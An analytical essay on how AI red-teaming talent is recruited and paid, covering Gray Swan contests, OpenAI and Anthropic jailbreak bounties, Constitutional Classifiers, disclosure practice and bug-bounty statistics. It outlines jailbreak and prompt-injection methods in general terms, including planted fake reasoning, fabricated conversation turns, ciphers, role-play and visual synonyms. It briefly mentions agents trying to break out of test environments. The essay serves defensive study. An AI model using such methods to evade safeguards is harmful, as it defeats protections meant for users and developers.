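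The researchers also had language models sort all the attempts into strategies, then cut the list to 27 by hand. The most successful strategy, with a success rate of 4.3%, was to plant text that looked like the agent's own reasoning. This comes closest to a new class of attack, because it makes sense only against models that write out their reasoning. But like other prompt injections, it relies on the model misjudging who wrote a piece of text, and contestants had already used it in the 2025 contest on agents.

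### Which attacks carry over to other models

Dziemian and colleagues reran the sample on all 13 models and two others. How well an attack worked on other models depended greatly on which model it had first broken. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, succeeded on Opus. Likewise, in the 2025 contest, attacks that worked on well-defended models also worked on weaker ones.

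The researchers suggest that attacks on the strongest models exploit deeper weaknesses in how models follow instructions. Part of the explanation may be simpler, because contestants could see what worked on an easy model and then try it on harder ones. An attack that broke Opus may therefore already have succeeded elsewhere. Chance also plays a part, since many successful attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model.

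If a company paid a flat rate for each successful attack, it would attract people to the easy targets, even though one attack on the best-defended model may be worth more than dozens on weak ones.

### Who wins

The Arena's top performer in its early days was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026). Kahn doesn't name him, but he is probably Wyatt Walls, a lawyer who led one of Gray Swan's tables of winnings with $10,870. Kolter said on Latent Space's podcast *Red-Teaming after Mythos* (2026) that he often looked to Walls for insights when new models came out.

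Kameron Bettridge, who competes as Clovis Mint, was fourth in the same table, less than $1,400 behind. He is a security engineer at the games company Blizzard and was 23 when *Forbes* profiled him in *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers*. He started jailbreaking for fun, partly because he had never fully supported AI and enjoyed seeing models fail.

| Person | Result | Background | Technical training? |
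|---|---|---|---|
| Wyatt Walls | First in a table of Arena winnings | Lawyer | None recorded |
| Kameron Bettridge | Tied for most successes in the 2025 agent contest | Security engineer | Yes |
| Valen Tagliabue | Won the first HackAPrompt | Psychology | None recorded |
| Ben Bowman | Led the DEF CON leaderboard at one point in 2023 | Cybersecurity student | Yes |

Two of these four people have technical training and two do not, but four are far too few to settle the question. They are also a biased sample, because a lawyer who beats hackers is more likely to be written about than another security engineer. Solomon Zoe and Bob1, who are second and third in the table of winnings, could have any job. Gray Swan says that some of its best red teamers began with no formal background, and mentions writers, lawyers and students. The company would also have to say how many outsiders and experts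 entered to show that outsiders do better.

Bettridge had 924 "unique breaks" in the agent contest, according to Croft in *Agent Red-Teaming*, an article on Gray Swan's website. If a unique break means one scenario on one model, there were at most 44 × 22 = 968, and Bettridge got 95% of them. He tied for first but came fourth on speed, so at least three other people apparently got the same number, and they may all have run out of targets. Such a score shows that a contestant was thorough, but not how many different ideas they used.

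Bettridge described one change of approach. A method that had worked on every other model kept failing on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and he spent several hours rewording it. He then started over with a different idea, first checking that it could get the model to do something harmless, and had a working attack in ten minutes. Automated attackers such as PAIR tend to get stuck where he first did. Bettridge also used automation for another scenario, having Claude write a false set of instructions more than 4,000 words long.

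Walls and Bettridge came from very different professions, but the attacks Croft describes are much alike. Both men made planted text appear to end, then added an invented conversation. They may have learned this from each other or from the Arena's online community, where members share tactics. Either way, hiring people with different backgrounds doesn't guarantee different attacks if they all practise in the same place.

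### From contests to paid work

Gray Swan uses its contests to recruit. By June 2025 it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from the Arena and had paid over $370,000 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). Bettridge became one of its red-team engineers while keeping his job at Blizzard. Ayla Croft, who competed in the first championship during power cuts in Puerto Rico (*Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*), later wrote for the company's blog.

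Few people can make a good living from prize money alone. The top earner in the table of winnings had made less than $11,000, and prizes often drop steeply after first place. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, first place paid $8,000 and seventh paid $250.

Some of the paid work takes place in private arenas. Companies rarely want the public to attack a product they haven't released, so Gray Swan offers them a group of about 20 people picked from its community. Its private arenas for AI developers sometimes use models without their usual safeguards, and participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

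On 20 October 2026, the company relaunched the public Arena with its biggest contest so far. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the AI company Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injections, and new scenarios were scheduled every week until 2 November. A person has to operate each AI agent under test, and the company bars anyone who ignores an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. Kahn reports this rule alongside other precautions, such as watching for agents that try to break out of the test environment, so it seems intended for safety rather than to keep machines from writing attacks.

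The new site also has beginners' challenges that stay open between contests, training certificates, and a way for the best performers to join the group that tests real products. Gray Swan had offered weekly training challenges since June 2025.

### The emotional cost

Red teamers who test for violent or abusive content have to read it when they succeed. WBUR's *AI red teams see the internet's worst so we don't have to* (2024) says the work can be "grueling and traumatic" and that some red teamers have called for more support. Its guests, Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer who specialises in AI, had both worked on red teams and written in *The Boston Globe* about the human toll.

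Two people's experience can't show how common such harm is, and the risk depends heavily on the task. Getting a shopping agent to post a false review, for example, is unlikely to upset anyone. Contestants can also skip an unpleasant scenario more easily than employees can. People who have signed a non-disclosure agreement may find it harder to talk about what they have read.

### Whether the pool is shrinking

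Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. In 2024, contestants mostly had to talk a chatbot into giving a forbidden answer. Now they may have to plant hidden text on a website or post images to a forum where an agent will find them, which takes more technical knowledge. Models have also become harder to break. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's group on the chat service Discord, and Fredrikson said the number would "definitely" be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them interested.

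The contests offer some support for this. The first championship and the later contest on indirect prompt injection both offered $40,000, but the number of contestants fell from 631 to 464, while the average number of attempts per person rose from 158 to 585. Between the two, a contest on agents offered four times as much prize money and drew almost 2,000 people, so some people may have skipped the later contest because they wanted better pay. Membership figures are a poor guide to participation. Gray Swan advertises a community of more than 23,000, but only a few hundred people entered the contest that Dziemian and colleagues studied, and about 50 of them did most of the work.

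A contest run by the bug-bounty company HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box also suggests that the hardest tasks are now beyond most entrants. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed its ten days of challenges. Of the 504 people who registered, 217 took an active part. About 98% of those solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence.

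Some AI agents may already be harder to fool than people. In another Arena contest, red teamers could choose to deceive a human worker or hijack an AI agent, each doing tasks in a web browser. Fredrikson said on the Latent Space podcast that skilled red teamers deceived the workers 60% to 70% of the time but hijacked a couple of the models only a handful of times. People ranked fourth for resistance. He added that models still fall for tricks that no person would, such as an email saying that everything is a simulation.

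Fredrikson still thinks newcomers can learn. He told Kahn that an undergraduate, even one from a non-technical field, could probably become "pretty competent" without years of experience. The HackerOne results partly support this view, since nearly everyone managed the first step, but many got stuck later.

Fredrikson has a commercial interest in both claims. Gray Swan sells AI companies access to its red teamers, who are more valuable if such people are scarce. It also needs beginners to replace those who leave. It has raised $40 million from investors, according to its *Latest News*.

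Another of the company's products, an automated attacker called Shade, may reduce the need for red teamers. Kolter said in June 2026 that Shade had become quite a bit better than people at breaking models. Fredrikson qualified this, saying that it finds more successful attacks than people do in a fixed time on a specific set of tasks. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI built their own automated attacker because they considered existing red teaming too hard to scale. But Kolter also said that training a program like Shade takes a lot of data from skilled red teamers, and contests are one way to get it.

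## How AI companies recruit: invited experts and paid bounties

Contests are open to nearly everyone, but AI companies often want to choose who attacks a model, especially before its release or when the answers could help someone make a weapon. They invite experts to test the model and report what they find, or offer a bounty for a particular result, usually a universal jailbreak. Invited experts can report anything that looks wrong, but companies pay bounties only for what the rules describe. This makes it hard to use bounties to find new classes of attack, because nobody can describe them in advance.

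### How OpenAI chooses its testers

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a testing campaign. Staff decide which risks matter most, based on early test results, past problems and what they expect the model to be able to do. They look for testers who know the relevant subjects, choose which version of the model to give them, and write instructions. After the testers report, staff work out which findings break the company's policies and turn some of them into automated tests.

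OpenAI's priorities depend on the model. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and signs that the model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. It also looks for variety in education, age, gender, location and language, and recruits academic groups and specialist firms as well as individuals.

Some of these people are experts in attacking systems, but many are experts in a subject where a model could do harm. A biologist can tell whether an answer about a laboratory procedure would work, which most jailbreakers cannot. Ahmad and colleagues expect this knowledge to matter more as models improve, because judging how dangerous an answer is will take more expertise. But finding a new way to obtain an answer is a different skill from judging it, and a company that recruits mainly for subject knowledge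 may not get many people who are good at finding new attacks.

Testers may receive any of four versions of a model.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model is capable of | Harder to use, and unlike the finished product |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model refuses when it should | Other protections are missing |
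| Before release, with all planned safeguards | Whether refusals and filters work together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that users face |
| After release | How the real product holds up | The public already has it |

Some testers use the ordinary product. Others connect their own programs directly to the model, or use a special screen that shows several replies side by side. Ahmad and colleagues call fair compensation, informed consent and mental-health support crucial, but they don't report pay rates or hours per tester.

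OpenAI's staff set the first priorities, and outsiders then refine or widen them, according to the company's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). This is sensible for checking known risks, but it brings in people who know about the dangers staff already have in mind. The company partly offsets this by giving some testers open-ended instructions.

### What invited testers found

Invited testers have bypassed safeguards in ways the company had missed. On DALL-E, red teamers got around the protection against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", harmless descriptions of things that look like the forbidden content. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before release. Avoiding the words a filter looks for is an old idea, but this version exploited the gap between what a phrase means and what a picture of it looks like, a problem that a filter for text alone would not face.

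Another discovery shows that a company can find the basis for a new attack without recognising it. Testers found that GPT-4 could read and write encoded text, including variants of Base64. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encode or compress a message that another could decode. Ahmad and colleagues mention no test of whether an encoded request would get past the model's refusals. Later in 2023, Wei and colleagues showed that it could. OpenAI may have checked this privately, but the published account describes the finding as a capability to measure rather than a weakness attackers could use.

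### The Sora protest

On 26 November 2024, five days after OpenAI published its account of external red teaming, some of its other invited testers protested. A group of artists with early access to Sora, the company's video generator, posted a tool on the AI-sharing website Hugging Face that let anyone use Sora. In an open letter, they complained that hundreds of artists were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company valued at $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it, and they thought the programme had more to do with publicity than with creative work or criticism.

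OpenAI suspended access after about three hours. It replied that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool, and that hundreds of artists had helped shape Sora's features and safeguards.

The artists were not a red team, so the protest doesn't show how OpenAI treats its security testers. But the company credited them with improving its safeguards, and people who do that work unpaid for one part of a company may reasonably ask why another part pays for it. Unpaid testers do get early access in return. Ahmad and colleagues worry that this is unfair, because testers often have their own research or business interests and get a head start on their competitors. An unpaid invitation also appeals most to people who want that head start, and they may not be the best at finding faults.

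### Anthropic's search for a universal jailbreak

In summer 2024, Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 for "novel, universal" jailbreaks of safeguards it had not yet released. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and from people who had already shown they could find jailbreaks. The bug-bounty company HackerOne helped manage the programme.

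The safeguards were filters called Constitutional Classifiers. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of rules for what to allow and block. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for example, but not one for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to write many sample requests and answers. Anthropic then had these translated into other languages and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filters would also learn to recognise disguised requests and answers.

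Entrants had to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each, and that none found a universal jailbreak. The research paper of the same name (2025) includes instructions for grading answers against a list of expected topics. An answer had to cover a minimum number of these topics, so a vague answer did not count.

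The result is less impressive than it sounds because the prototype refused too many harmless requests, and a filter that blocks too much is naturally hard to get past. The prototype was also expensive to run, and Anthropic said it might not be practical to use.

### The public test in February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the filters in place. The eight questions were all about chemical weapons. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get answers to all eight and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

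Anthropic counted 339 participants, about 3,700 hours of work and more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. More people probably tried, since the company's chart shows 339 users passing the first question. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did over the next two.

| Entrant | Anthropic's verdict on the method | Prize |
|---|---|---|
| Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova (a team) | Universal | $20,000 |
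| Valen Tagliabue | First to answer all eight, but not universal | $10,000 |
| Hunter Senft-Grupp | Borderline universal | $25,000 shared between these two entrants |
| Andres Aldana | All eight, but not universal | |

The borderline method did not qualify because it needed substantial changes for some questions, and the user had to supply parts of the answer to the last one. Tagliabue was already known, having won the first round of HackAPrompt.

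Anthropic described the most successful strategies only in general terms. Participants used ciphers and encodings to get answers past the output filter, set up role-play scenarios, replaced the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless words, and used prompt injection. All of these techniques were known by early 2023. The brief descriptions could leave out a new idea, but they suggest that people broke a new defence by adapting old classes of attack, much as Nasr and colleagues later did.

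The filters were trained on known jailbreak styles, yet people still got past them with known families of jailbreak. In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, the filters had cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Such a test can measure progress against attacks like those in the collection, but it is a poor guide to what a determined person will do next.

The public test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned immediately whether an answer had enough detail, because an automatic grader compared it with one from a model without safeguards. A criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix weaknesses it learned of.

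The open test succeeded where the invitation-only bounty failed, although the number of hours was similar. The open test let in more kinds of people, but it also had fewer questions, a single subject and instant feedback, and the earlier filters were unusually strict. Any of these could explain the difference.

The $55,000 in prizes comes to about $15 for each hour participants spent. Nearly all of those hours were unpaid, which is part of why companies find bounties attractive.

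### Newer bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic raised its top reward to $25,000 in May 2025, when it tested updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It said in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) that it was keeping the programme invitation-only so that it could give timely feedback. It brought back participants from the year before, accepted new applicants, and moved everyone on to Claude Opus 4 when the first round ended. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that people had noticed on social media or forums, an easy way to learn from hobbyists who would never apply.

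Bounty hunters do only part of the testing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), who worked on a later version of the filters, thank red teamers recruited through HackerOne, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, and the research organisation FAR.AI.

OpenAI's bounties for biology are stricter about the form of the attack. In 2025, the company offered $25,000 to the first person with a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks (OpenAI, 2025). The first team to do so with several prompts would get $10,000. In April 2026, the company kept the same top reward for GPT-5.5 but cut the questions to five. On 9 July 2026, it made the programme permanent and private, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

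That November, headlines reported a much larger OpenAI bounty of $172,000. This is the most someone can earn for an exceptional flaw in the company's software, and it does not apply to jailbreaks (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). More ordinary critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. OpenAI therefore pays more for a universal biology jailbreak than for most critical software flaws, but less than for exceptional ones.

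OpenAI also has a public bounty for safety problems, launched in March 2026. It covers prompt injections that take over a user's AI agent, provided they work at least half the time, but not jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). The top payment is $7,500, according to Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT.

When OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in 2023, it explained why it separated model safety problems from software flaws. Safety problems, it said, "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). A programmer can often close a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but to fix a jailbreak, the company has to work out how broad the weakness is and then train a model or filter to resist the whole class of attacks.

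| Programme | Who may enter | Top reward | Scope | Secrecy | More for a new class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from summer 2024 | Invited applicants | $15,000 | One jailbreak for ten questions on weapons | Unreleased safeguards | Call asks for "novel" jailbreaks, with no separate rate |
| Anthropic's public test, February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 | One jailbreak for eight questions on chemical weapons | Company named winners and outlined methods | No |
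| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited applicants | $25,000 | Universal jailbreaks on weapons | Unreleased safeguards | No |
| OpenAI biology bounty for GPT-5, 2025 | Invited or accepted applicants | $25,000 | One prompt for ten questions | Non-disclosure agreement | No, but more for one prompt than for several |
| OpenAI biology bounty, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Universal jailbreaks | Non-disclosure agreement | No |
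| OpenAI safety bounty, from March 2026 | Public | $7,500 | Agent hijacking and other abuse; no jailbreaks | – | No |
| OpenAI security bounty, from November 2026 | Security researchers | $172,000 with bonuses | Software flaws | – | Does not apply |

### Paying for breadth instead of novelty

None of these programmes advertises a higher rate for a new class of attack than for a new instance of an old one. Anthropic asked for novelty in 2024 but defined only universality, which meant getting answers to a set number of harmful questions. By May 2025 it was asking simply for "verified universal jailbreaks".

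A jailbreak that works on everything is certainly dangerous, so companies have good reason to pay for it. But a new class of attack will often be unreliable when somebody first finds it. Suppose a technique works on each question with probability q. If the questions are independent, the chance that one prompt will answer all n of them is

qⁿ

If q is 80%, the chance of succeeding on every question is about 11% for ten questions and 33% for five. An entrant can keep rewording the prompt until it works, but that means refining one instance of an attack, which automated attackers already do well. Someone with a strange new idea that worked on eight questions out of ten would get a smaller award only if OpenAI chose to give one.

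For the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 bounties, OpenAI also asked for a single prompt that worked from a new chat without triggering moderation. That seems to exclude attacks that build up over a conversation, which made up most of the successful human attacks in Scale AI's experiment. OpenAI reserved the full reward in both bounties for the first winner. A second entry that reached the same result through a completely different weakness would have taught the company more than another version of the first, but OpenAI promised no reward for it.

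Anthropic and its partners may be about to build a similar preference into an industry-wide standard. In mid-2026 they began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. According to Quartz (2026), it has four measures: how much capability the attacker gains, how broad that gain is, how easily the jailbreak can be turned into a weapon, and how easily others could discover the method. These measures make sense for deciding how urgently to respond. But if companies also used them to set rewards, an obscure new attack could score low because few people would think of it.

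A company could reward new kinds of attack by training its filters on the entries it receives and paying a bonus for any later entry that still works. This would take extra work after each submission, and entrants would have to trust the company to tell them the result.

### The case for vetting and secrecy

Companies vet entrants partly because a successful test produces something dangerous. A person who gets a model to answer all of OpenAI's biology questions has information the company is trying to keep from the public and a method for getting more. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and they recommend strictly controlling who sees it. Secrecy also gives the company time to train a filter on the example, as Peng and colleagues did, before attackers can use the method.

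In 2025, Anthropic published the general idea and kept the prompts secret, which worked because the ideas were old. With a new class of attack, the idea is often the valuable part, so withholding the prompts may not be enough. The researchers in Rome withheld their poems, but anyone who had heard that verse confuses chatbots could write some, or have a language model do it.

Vetting is a reasonable way to avoid wasting time on weak entries, but it favours people who are good at well-known attacks, which is a drawback for a company that wants unfamiliar ones. OpenAI's application asks for a name, affiliation and experience, and its invitations go to "a vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers". Anthropic asked for a record of finding jailbreaks. A lawyer or linguist with no record would first have to establish one elsewhere, probably in a public contest where competitors learn one another's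 tricks.

Non-disclosure agreements keep useful information from people outside the program. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) put all prompts, replies, findings and communications under one. A tester who discovers a weakness that other companies' models share apparently can't warn those companies without permission, and an academic can't publish the work. If 200 experts spend months on a model and find nothing, that is useful evidence of its strength, but outsiders will learn of it only if OpenAI tells them.

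### Red teaming as display

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a serious test from one done for show. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including ones by Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their goals and methods differed, and no common standard governed what organisers had to disclose. The organisers of only three exercises shared specific examples of the harmful behaviour they had found. Anthropic released the full set of attacks from one of these three, its 2022 crowdworker study.

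Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do good work in private, but they say that treating red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater" because it reassures regulators without giving them anything definite to check. The choice of testers can also bias the result. Crowds with little time tended to go for whatever was easiest to break, while invited experts chose different risks and explored them in more detail. A company that reports only that "experts tested the model" leaves out most of what readers need to judge the claim.

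The researchers propose a list of questions for organisers to answer, such as who took part and why, what resources they had, who may read the findings, and how anyone will check the fixes. Anthropic's report on its public test answers many of these. It gives the number of people and hours, explains how the grader worked, and states that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions to it. OpenAI's description of external red teaming is more useful as a guide to running a campaign than as evidence about any particular one, since it doesn't report how many testers took part or how often they succeeded.

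### Jailbreaks outside the bounties

A jailbreak reported outside invited testing and bounty programs can have serious consequences. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around 10 June 2026 with filters against requests for help with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Their report led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

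Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any ability unique to its strongest models. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. It also opened a programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. When it announced its draft severity scale, Anthropic said that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. The lack of one may help explain why a single report had such drastic consequences.

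0DIN, an independent bounty programme for AI, said in *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* that it already had eleven attacks on the same model. It tests each new model against everything that has worked before, so these may well have been old methods that still worked. It also has a business interest in showing that such a collection is valuable.

When a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass its filters, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) disagreed, saying that the restriction was broken within days. A reader commenting there credited Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker known for attacking new models soon after their release. Bounties avoid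 many such disputes by setting the questions and the standard of success beforehand.

In July 2026, Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and was withholding it. Until he shares the method, nobody else can test his claim, and companies can't fix the weakness, if it exists.

If he has such a method, the existing bounties may offer him little. The OpenAI programme covers biology, so a technique that works on other subjects would earn nothing unless it also passed the biology test. Its non-disclosure agreement would stop him from showing the result to an audience, and many of the early jailbreakers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed cared more about fun, curiosity or recognition than about money. Since June, anyone who reports a serious jailbreak also has to consider that a government might respond by taking the model away from everyone, including them.

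## What software bug bounties show about using many searchers

Software companies paid outsiders to find security flaws long before anyone paid for jailbreaks. Their records are relevant to a choice AI companies also face, whether to keep a few good testers or continually bring in new ones. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examines the rewards that 35 public programmes on HackerOne had paid by February 2016. The title comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who meant that if enough people look, any bug will be easy for somebody to find.

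### How quickly one person's finds fall off

Within a single programme, the number of people who reached a k-th rewarded find fell roughly as

1 / k^1.85

For every 100 people with one find, about 28 would have a second and one or two would have a tenth. When the researchers counted each person's finds across all 35 programmes, the exponent fell to 1.05, which gives about 48 people with a second find and nine with a tenth. Many people who had stopped finding bugs in one company's software were still finding them elsewhere.

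Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory of software testing. Each tester's mix of skills and habits of thought exposes some bugs that other people miss, but once the tester has found those, the rest are much harder to find. A programme therefore needs new people, and the data seem to support this. The number of bugs found grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. They advise companies to spend money on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. They also criticise Uber for using its bounty to pick permanent security staff, since testers add to one another's work more than they replace it.

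The evidence for that advice is weaker than it looks. On the same curve, only 28% of people with one find went on to a second, but about 84% of those with ten went on to an eleventh. The people with ten were presumably better or more committed, and a company would be unwise to let them go. People also leave for reasons other than running out of ideas. In the researchers' simplest analysis, each new programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one, because newer software offered easier rewards. The researchers had no record of hours worked, so they couldn't separate boredom from exhaustion. A list of rewards also omits people who searched and found nothing. A famous company with a lot of code will attract more searchers and have more bugs anyway, so doubling the number of searchers at one company might add much less than the curve suggests.

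Later evidence from Google favours both groups. In July 2024 the company raised its bounties, by up to 200% for the most serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that Google then received more high-value bugs, partly because veterans turned their attention back to it and partly because top researchers joined for the first time. According to heise online's *Google*, the company paid a record $17.1 million to 747 people in 2025, compared with $11.8 million to 660 people in 2024. Payments rose by 45% and the number of people paid by 13%.

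### Estimating what nobody has found yet

A company that has collected hundreds of successful attacks wants to know whether its testers are still likely to find a new class. Ecologists have a similar problem when they collect insects in a rainforest, where most species are rare and any sample misses many of them. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies the ecologists' statistics to software testing. It treats each test input as a captured insect, and the behaviour the input triggers, such as a particular path through the code, as the insect's species. For a red team, each successful attack would be an insect and its attack class the species.

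*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends the Good-Turing estimate for the chance that the next find belongs to an unseen species. In its simplest form this is

U ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of successes so far and f₁ is the number of classes that have appeared exactly once. With 600 successes and 12 classes seen once, U is 12/600, or 2%. If nothing changed, the company could expect about one new class in its next 50 successes.

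This works because any one of the 600 successes, had it come last, would have looked new only if none of the other 599 belonged to its class. That is true of 12 of the 600, or 2%.

Böhme tested such estimates by running a fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. A fuzzer is a tool that tests software with large numbers of generated inputs. The estimates were reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer adjusts its inputs based on what it has already found. A red team has far less data, and with only 12 classes to count, chance alone could easily move the 2% estimate by half a percentage point or more.

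The estimate also depends on how people define the classes. Narrow classes are more likely to have only one example, which raises U. Copying lowers U. When a contestant reuses one template 200 times, n grows by 200 and f₁ doesn't grow, so the search looks nearly complete even though nobody has tried anything new. Counting each person's reuse of a template as one success would help.

The formula fails worst when the defences or the testers change, because it assumes that the next success will come from the same source as the earlier ones. A fix may stop the most common attacks and leave rare ones as the main way in. A new model may have skills that the old one lacked. U also describes only what the current testers are likely to find. If none of them would think of writing in verse, their record will include no attacks in verse.

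Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations. In August 2026, he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos could find no more flaws in the code and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed none. The security company Aisle then ran its own AI system and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. This account comes from Aisle's blog (Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*), though the blog reproduces Stenberg's posts.

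### A staffing example

Suppose a tester has a 0.1 chance of finding a new class of attack in the first week on a model, and the chance in each later week is 0.1 divided by the week number. It is 0.05 in the second week and 0.033 in the third. The figures are invented, but the shape resembles what Maillart and colleagues believed about bug hunters. One person working for 20 weeks can expect

0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20) ≈ 0.36

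new classes. Twenty people working for one week each can expect 20 × 0.1 = 2.0, for the same number of paid weeks.

Some of those 2.0 finds will be duplicates. If five undiscovered classes exist, all are equally easy to find, and the testers think independently, the expected number of different classes found is 5 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 1.7. If all 20 testers learned the same tricks in the same forum and try the same things, they will find no more than one person would in one week, and the expected number falls to 0.1.

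Training reduces the advantage further. The table shows how many new classes a company could expect from 20 paid weeks, before removing duplicates, if each tester needs no training or three weeks of it.

| Plan | No training | Three weeks' training each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person for 20 weeks | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 2 people for 10 weeks | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| 4 people for 5 weeks | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 5 people for 4 weeks | 1.04 | 0.50 |
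| 20 people for 1 week | 2.00 | 0 |

When training is included, the best plan in the table is a small group that stays for a few weeks. Contest organizers don't have to provide training because contestants train themselves at their own expense.

The example also assumes that people get worse at finding new things the longer they look. A tester whose chance stayed at 0.1 every week would match the 20 newcomers, with 2.0 expected finds, and would need training only once. Aisle, for example, already knew curl well when it beat the other two systems. Its engineers had spent about a year on the code, and by October 2026 they had found 35 CVEs, more than any other group or person (Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*). A rule that replaced testers after a few weeks would have removed this team, although experience doesn't explain all of its success, because the engineers also had AI tools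 and worked closely with curl's developers.

A company can also move experienced people to a different model, as bug hunters move between programmes. That may restore some of the first week's advantage without the need to train someone new.

### What automation did to bug bounties

In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW became the first autonomous tester to lead HackerOne's US rankings, according to its maker (XBOW, *The Road to Top 1*). It had submitted more than 1,000 reports in a few months (Abdullahi, 2025, *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne’s Leaderboard*). By August it had also led the global rankings, and the company turned to testing customers' software before release (Waisman, 2025, *XBOW on HackerOne*).

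XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that people still chose the website to attack and that they checked the findings before submission because HackerOne required it for AI reports. Before that check, XBOW used ordinary programs rather than a language model to confirm that a flaw was real. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a professor who worked on XBOW, credited its success to this step. A high ranking shows that a machine can find many flaws quickly, but not whether any of them were of a new kind.

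Other people used language models with less checking and sent the results to curl. In September 2025 curl's security team of seven was receiving three or four reports a week, compared with about two a week over the previous six years, when it received almost 600 in total (Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Many now described functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened. The share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%, according to the Russian-language news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Curl stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

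| Date | Reports to curl | What curl did |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | Paid for valid reports |
| February 2026 | Many false | Ended the bounty |
| May 2026 | More than one a day, mostly credible | Kept reviewing without paying |
| July 2026 | None accepted | Took a month off |
| October 2026 | About ten a day at the peak | Moved minor flaws to a public list |

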